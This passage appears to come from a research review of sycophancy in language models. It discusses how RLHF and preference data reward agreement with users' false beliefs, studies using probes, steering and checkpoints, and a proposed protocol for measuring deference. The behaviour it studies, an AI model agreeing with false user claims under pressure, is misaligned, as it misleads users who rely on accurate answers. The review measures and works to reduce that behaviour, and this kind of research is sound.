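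They measured g for false beliefs by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

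They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and prove that this stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the trained model. They did not train a model this way. Their theory and tests cover only false beliefs, so they don't show whether such a penalty would make a real model more reluctant to agree with true claims.

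Newer data suggest that the reward for agreement is weaker than the standard explanation implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses in three collections of human preferences validated the user. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points:

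| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for validation is small overall, and for factual claims it is stronger when the claim is valid, which should help discrimination. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models and strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many valid claims, raters can reward agreement because the claims are valid, yet the model can still learn to agree whether or not a claim is valid. In the three-part model, w_U or b would then rise even though the raters cared only about the truth.

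Automated judges can also increase inappropriate agreement. In the same study, a language model judge used scoring rules based on values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, Llama 3.2 3B's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the rules emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. This effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values because they were likely to favour sycophancy.

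### Training examples in which users are sometimes right

An early remedy used the kind of balanced data that the three-part model implies is needed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned 17 public language datasets into true and false statements, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a user who agreed or disagreed with each statement, regardless of whether it was true. Neither always agreeing with the user nor always disagreeing would score well on such data.

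Wei and colleagues also removed the statements that each model judged incorrectly when no user gave an opinion. If a model has no evidence about a claim, it can't distinguish the correct label from a random one, so training on that claim can't teach it to rely on evidence instead of the user. Flan-PaLM-62B, a Google model, behaved erratically after training without this filter and almost perfectly after training with it.

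The main factual test consisted of 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums when no user gave an opinion, but tended to accept them when a user gave one. After the training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, while the smallest, Flan-PaLM-8B, accepted all of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model had been guessing, in which case the filter would have kept many claims that the model didn't know.

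Because every sum was false, the test can't distinguish a larger w_E from a general tendency to disagree. Better evidence that deference fell is that the trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics and philosophy with no right answer. Adding true sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 would have shown whether the larger models still agreed with correct claims. This check matters because Ma and colleagues' training against pressure also cut justified corrections by about 50 points.

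### Truth that a model represents but does not use

A model can contain information that its answers don't use, so raising w_E may not require teaching it new facts. Laubrock looked for such information with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones in new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

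He compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, using the same plain prompt for both. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He calculated d' from the AUC of the log-odds, so the threshold for answering "true" could not affect it. The highest possible d' in this test was 4.54:

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
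|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all six base models, but four of the models did not do so in their answers. Post-training greatly improved the answers of those four. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions put little of their probability on "True" or "False".

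The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement. A failure to process the word "not" would explain this better than a strict threshold, which can't account for a low or negative d'. When Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones, it reversed true and false in both base models. The probe seemed to track whether the city and the country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe separated true from false negated statements in the right direction.

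A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answer, so Laubrock also ran the base model with some of its activations replaced by those of the fine-tuned version. Replacing the activations for the words after the statement, halfway through the network, raised d' from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, on a subset of 300 pairs. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model used the statement when processing the rest of the prompt. In OLMo 2, it had also changed the representation of the statement itself. Copying only the statement's activations at an earlier layer transferred up to 82% of the improvement.

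Post-training, however, made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Across the six model families, d' fell by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), although probes could still separate the texts well. With the original prompt, d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it fell with all three prompts that Laubrock tried in only 8.

Where intermediate versions were available, most of the decline in discrimination came from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimization. On textbook summaries, for example, Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during fine-tuning and then stayed near zero. Comparing models only before and after preference optimization would have missed this drop.

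Most of the models went from underusing stated base rates to overusing them after post-training. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models' log-odds were more extreme in general. The effect of the stated share still grew in five families relative to the spread of each model's log-odds, but with another wording it grew in only one of the three families retested.

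### What 2,000 labelled examples changed

A possible reason for these opposite effects is that the training data taught one task and not the other. Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none to judge who had written a text. To test this idea, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, 1,994 judgments about who wrote a news article. The table shows the resulting d' for four kinds of text, averaged over three training runs:

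| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated yes/no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved discrimination for news and textbook summaries, but fine-tuning on an unrelated task did not. Fine-tuning can also shift the criterion, c, a long way when discrimination does not improve. This happened with random labels, where c varied from −1.10 to 2.33 between runs.

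The same correct labels made the models worse than chance on chat messages, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats in the same way. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model, before fine-tuning, to recognise AI-written news, then applied it to the chats, which it ranked the wrong way round. Across the 300 chats, the probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

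Training on correct truth labels could fail in the same way on user claims. If most of the false claims in the training data were popular myths, a model could learn to reject whatever is widely believed, including true claims. The tester should therefore include kinds of claims that were not in the training data.

The experiment didn't reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline remains unknown. No user asserted the statements or texts that the models judged, so the results concern w_E and b, but not w_U.

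### Moving the criterion without changing discrimination

Dong and colleagues tried to move the criterion alone. They used their questions about tools, described earlier, which form a test called FLIPACT. A rule calculates the strength of the evidence for each question. Let v be how far the situation is from normal and m the change the tool makes. The evidence is then:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a v of −2. A humidifier with an m of 2 brings it back to normal, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". An industrial dehumidifier with an m of −3 makes it even drier, so ΔU is −3 and the right answer is "no". If the room is dangerously wet, the answers for the two tools are reversed, so the right answer depends on the state of the room as well as what the tool does.

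For each of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures discrimination, and τ is the criterion. A positive τ means a model is biased against acting, and a negative τ means the reverse. Discrimination generally rose with size within a model family, but the criterion depended less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had opposite biases, with τ values of 2.18 and −1.10.

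With the standard wording, τ was positive in 18 of the 21 models for which it could be estimated well, though in some of those 18 the positive value came mostly from the preference for answering "no" described earlier.

To move the criterion, Dong and colleagues first found a direction in a model's activations that separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers. Adding this direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, made it readier to act. They then used distillation, which trains a model to imitate another one, to make the change permanent. Each of four models learned to imitate its own steered version. For comparison, they also trained the same models on correct labels:

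| Model | a and τ at the start | After distillation | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 1.88 | 0.73, 0.86 | 1.22, 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 2.17 | 0.35, 0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, 3.47 | 0.42, 0.19 | 1.16, 0.08 |

Distillation moved τ toward acting in all four models without significantly changing discrimination, a. Accuracy rose by one to five points because all four had started out too reluctant to act. The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is stronger for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b than for the other two, whose estimates were too uncertain to rule out a meaningful change. Dong and colleagues had also chosen a steering strength that left discrimination nearly unchanged, so steering in general may change it more.

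Training on correct labels raised a in every model, increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought τ close to 0. Part of the change in τ follows from the larger a, because a constant reluctance matters less when the evidence has more weight. But for Qwen3-8B, the rise in a alone would have lowered τ only from 2.33 to about 1.0. It fell to −0.02, so the constant must have changed too. The same calculation shows that the constant also changed in the other three models.

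The distilled change carried over to six other benchmarks, but the gain in discrimination from labels did not consistently carry over. On FLIPACT, most of the distilled change was a stronger preference for "yes", since it mostly changed direction when the question was reversed. But the distilled models also became more likely to act on benchmarks with no "yes" answer. For two of the four models, Dong and colleagues also trained versions only to favour "yes", and these changed less on those benchmarks than the distilled versions.

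FLIPACT tests decisions to act, not judgments of user claims, and its questions don't include a user's opinion. It therefore shows that training can shift a model's general readiness to say "yes" separately from discrimination, but not that training can do the same for deference to users.

### Truth margin and push

De Marez and colleagues did include pressure to accept a false answer in their study of 56 open-weight models. The truth margin is the log-odds a model assigns to the right answer over the wrong one when nobody endorses either. The push is how far an endorsement of the wrong answer reduces that margin. The model switches to the wrong answer when the push exceeds the margin. For example, a model with a margin of 8 keeps the right answer under a push of 6, even though a push of 3 is enough to switch a model with a margin of 2. In the three-part model, the margin comes from w_E ×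 E and the push from w_U.

On questions that both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model answered correctly at first, instruction tuning cut the rate of giving in from 23.3% to 16.3%. It raised the median margin by 10.75 but also tended to make the push larger. This is partly because tuned models have more extreme log-odds, with margins 3.9 times as spread out. Relative to each model's own spread, the margin rose by 1.10 standard deviations, and the push did not reliably change. Instruction tuning therefore made the models more robust mainly by strengthening their preference for the truth, not by making them less responsive to pressure.

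This benefit depended on model size. In 17 of 23 pairs, the tuned model gave in less often than its base model under the kind of pressure that affected it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Small models that got worse with tuning usually got much worse. In the smallest models, tuning increased the margin only modestly and increased the push even relative to the model's own spread. Larger models had larger margins, whether base or tuned, but sensitivity to pressure fell with size among tuned models and rose slightly among base models.

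These results explain a fall in F, since every endorsed answer was false. They do not show whether the larger tuned models would still accept a correct answer from a user.

### When deference appears

If preference optimization were the main source of sycophancy, base models should show little of it. Huang and Cai (2026) tested this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* using 741 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each running from a base model to a released one, and 504 were from pretraining.

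Each test began with a short account of a person's action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, as "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. The user then expressed one of the two opinions or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Because the tests paired each user opinion with each first verdict, the effect of the user's opinion directly measures w_U rather than a general preference for one verdict.

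Models in most lineages already deferred to users before post-training, but they began doing so at different points. The smaller K2-Horizon model did so at the first available checkpoint. In OLMo-3 7B, deference rose sharply when the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. The gap between how often the model changed its verdict after an opposing opinion and after the neutral remark grew from 24 to 59 percentage points. In Apertus v1 8B, this gap stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

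Post-training raised average deference in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 points between the base and released versions. One version of OLMo-3 7B became less likely to yield, while another, trained for explicit reasoning, became more likely to. These results count against the view that preference optimization usually creates the behaviour, but they are compatible with the theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, because amplification requires some sycophancy to exist already. The data, the training method and sometimes the size of the model change together, so Huang and Cai can say when deference changed but not which of these factors caused it.

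Models with similar averages can also differ greatly on individual questions. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama-3.1 8B base model, only from 49% to 60%. A model's own checkpoint after preference optimization predicted well which questions the released version would yield on, while models that shared only its base were much worse predictors. To learn what training did to a model, a developer should therefore test that model's earlier checkpoints on the same questions, not a related model.

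### A before-and-after protocol

To measure how a stage of training changed agreement with user claims, the tester should give the same claims to the checkpoints from before and after that stage. The claims should again come in matched pairs, and the tester should keep all of them and make sure none appear in the training data.

The wording must also stay the same. Base models often can't follow a chat format, so the main comparison should use plain text for every checkpoint. Assistants can then be retested in chat format, with those results reported separately. If a checkpoint puts little probability on the possible answers, its results are weak evidence about its judgment. Laubrock set the minimum for this probability at 30%.

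Each claim needs the three versions described earlier, in which nobody holds it, the user asserts it, or the user denies it. The test also needs reversed questions and a matched control, because Huang and Zhang found a shift toward "no" under pressure. The prompt should have several wordings, because the estimated effect of post-training on d' averaged 0.43 but changed by 0.30 on average between two of Laubrock's prompts.

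The log-odds of the answers give an ROC curve for each checkpoint and each of the user's stances. From the curve, the tester can calculate the AUC and check for unequal spreads before interpreting c. The table shows how to read the changes, with "true" as the positive answer:

| Change between checkpoints | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|
| The AUC rises whoever holds the claim | The evidence counts for more |
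| c falls when the user asserts a claim and rises when the user denies it | The user's stance counts for more |
| c falls by about the same amount in all cases | The model has become readier to agree in general |
| The AUC falls only when the user gives an opinion | The user's opinion now interferes with the use of evidence |

Suppose c was −0.4 for asserted claims and 0.2 for denied ones before training, and −1.0 and 0.0 afterwards. The average fell from −0.1 to −0.5, so the model became more inclined to say "true" in general. Half the gap between the two values grew from 0.3 to 0.5, so the model also became more deferential. If the AUC also rose, these figures would understate both effects, because a greater weight on evidence pulls c toward 0. The probit regression described earlier can estimate all these changes together if it has a term for each checkpoint.

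To learn whether the content of the training data caused a change, the tester also needs a version of the model trained on the same examples with shuffled labels. Laubrock used this kind of control, as did Dong and colleagues.

None of these studies has applied the whole protocol to user claims. Laubrock compared discrimination and the criterion across training stages, but without a user who held a view. De Marez and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same questions, but the endorsed answers were always false. Huang and Cai came closest by varying the user's stance across many checkpoints and, at some of them, also using 240 factual claims with known truth values. But they measured how far answers moved under pressure, so a corrected mistake counted the same as an abandoned right answer. Analyzing the answers to true and false claims separately would be the next step toward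 estimating d' and c at each stage.
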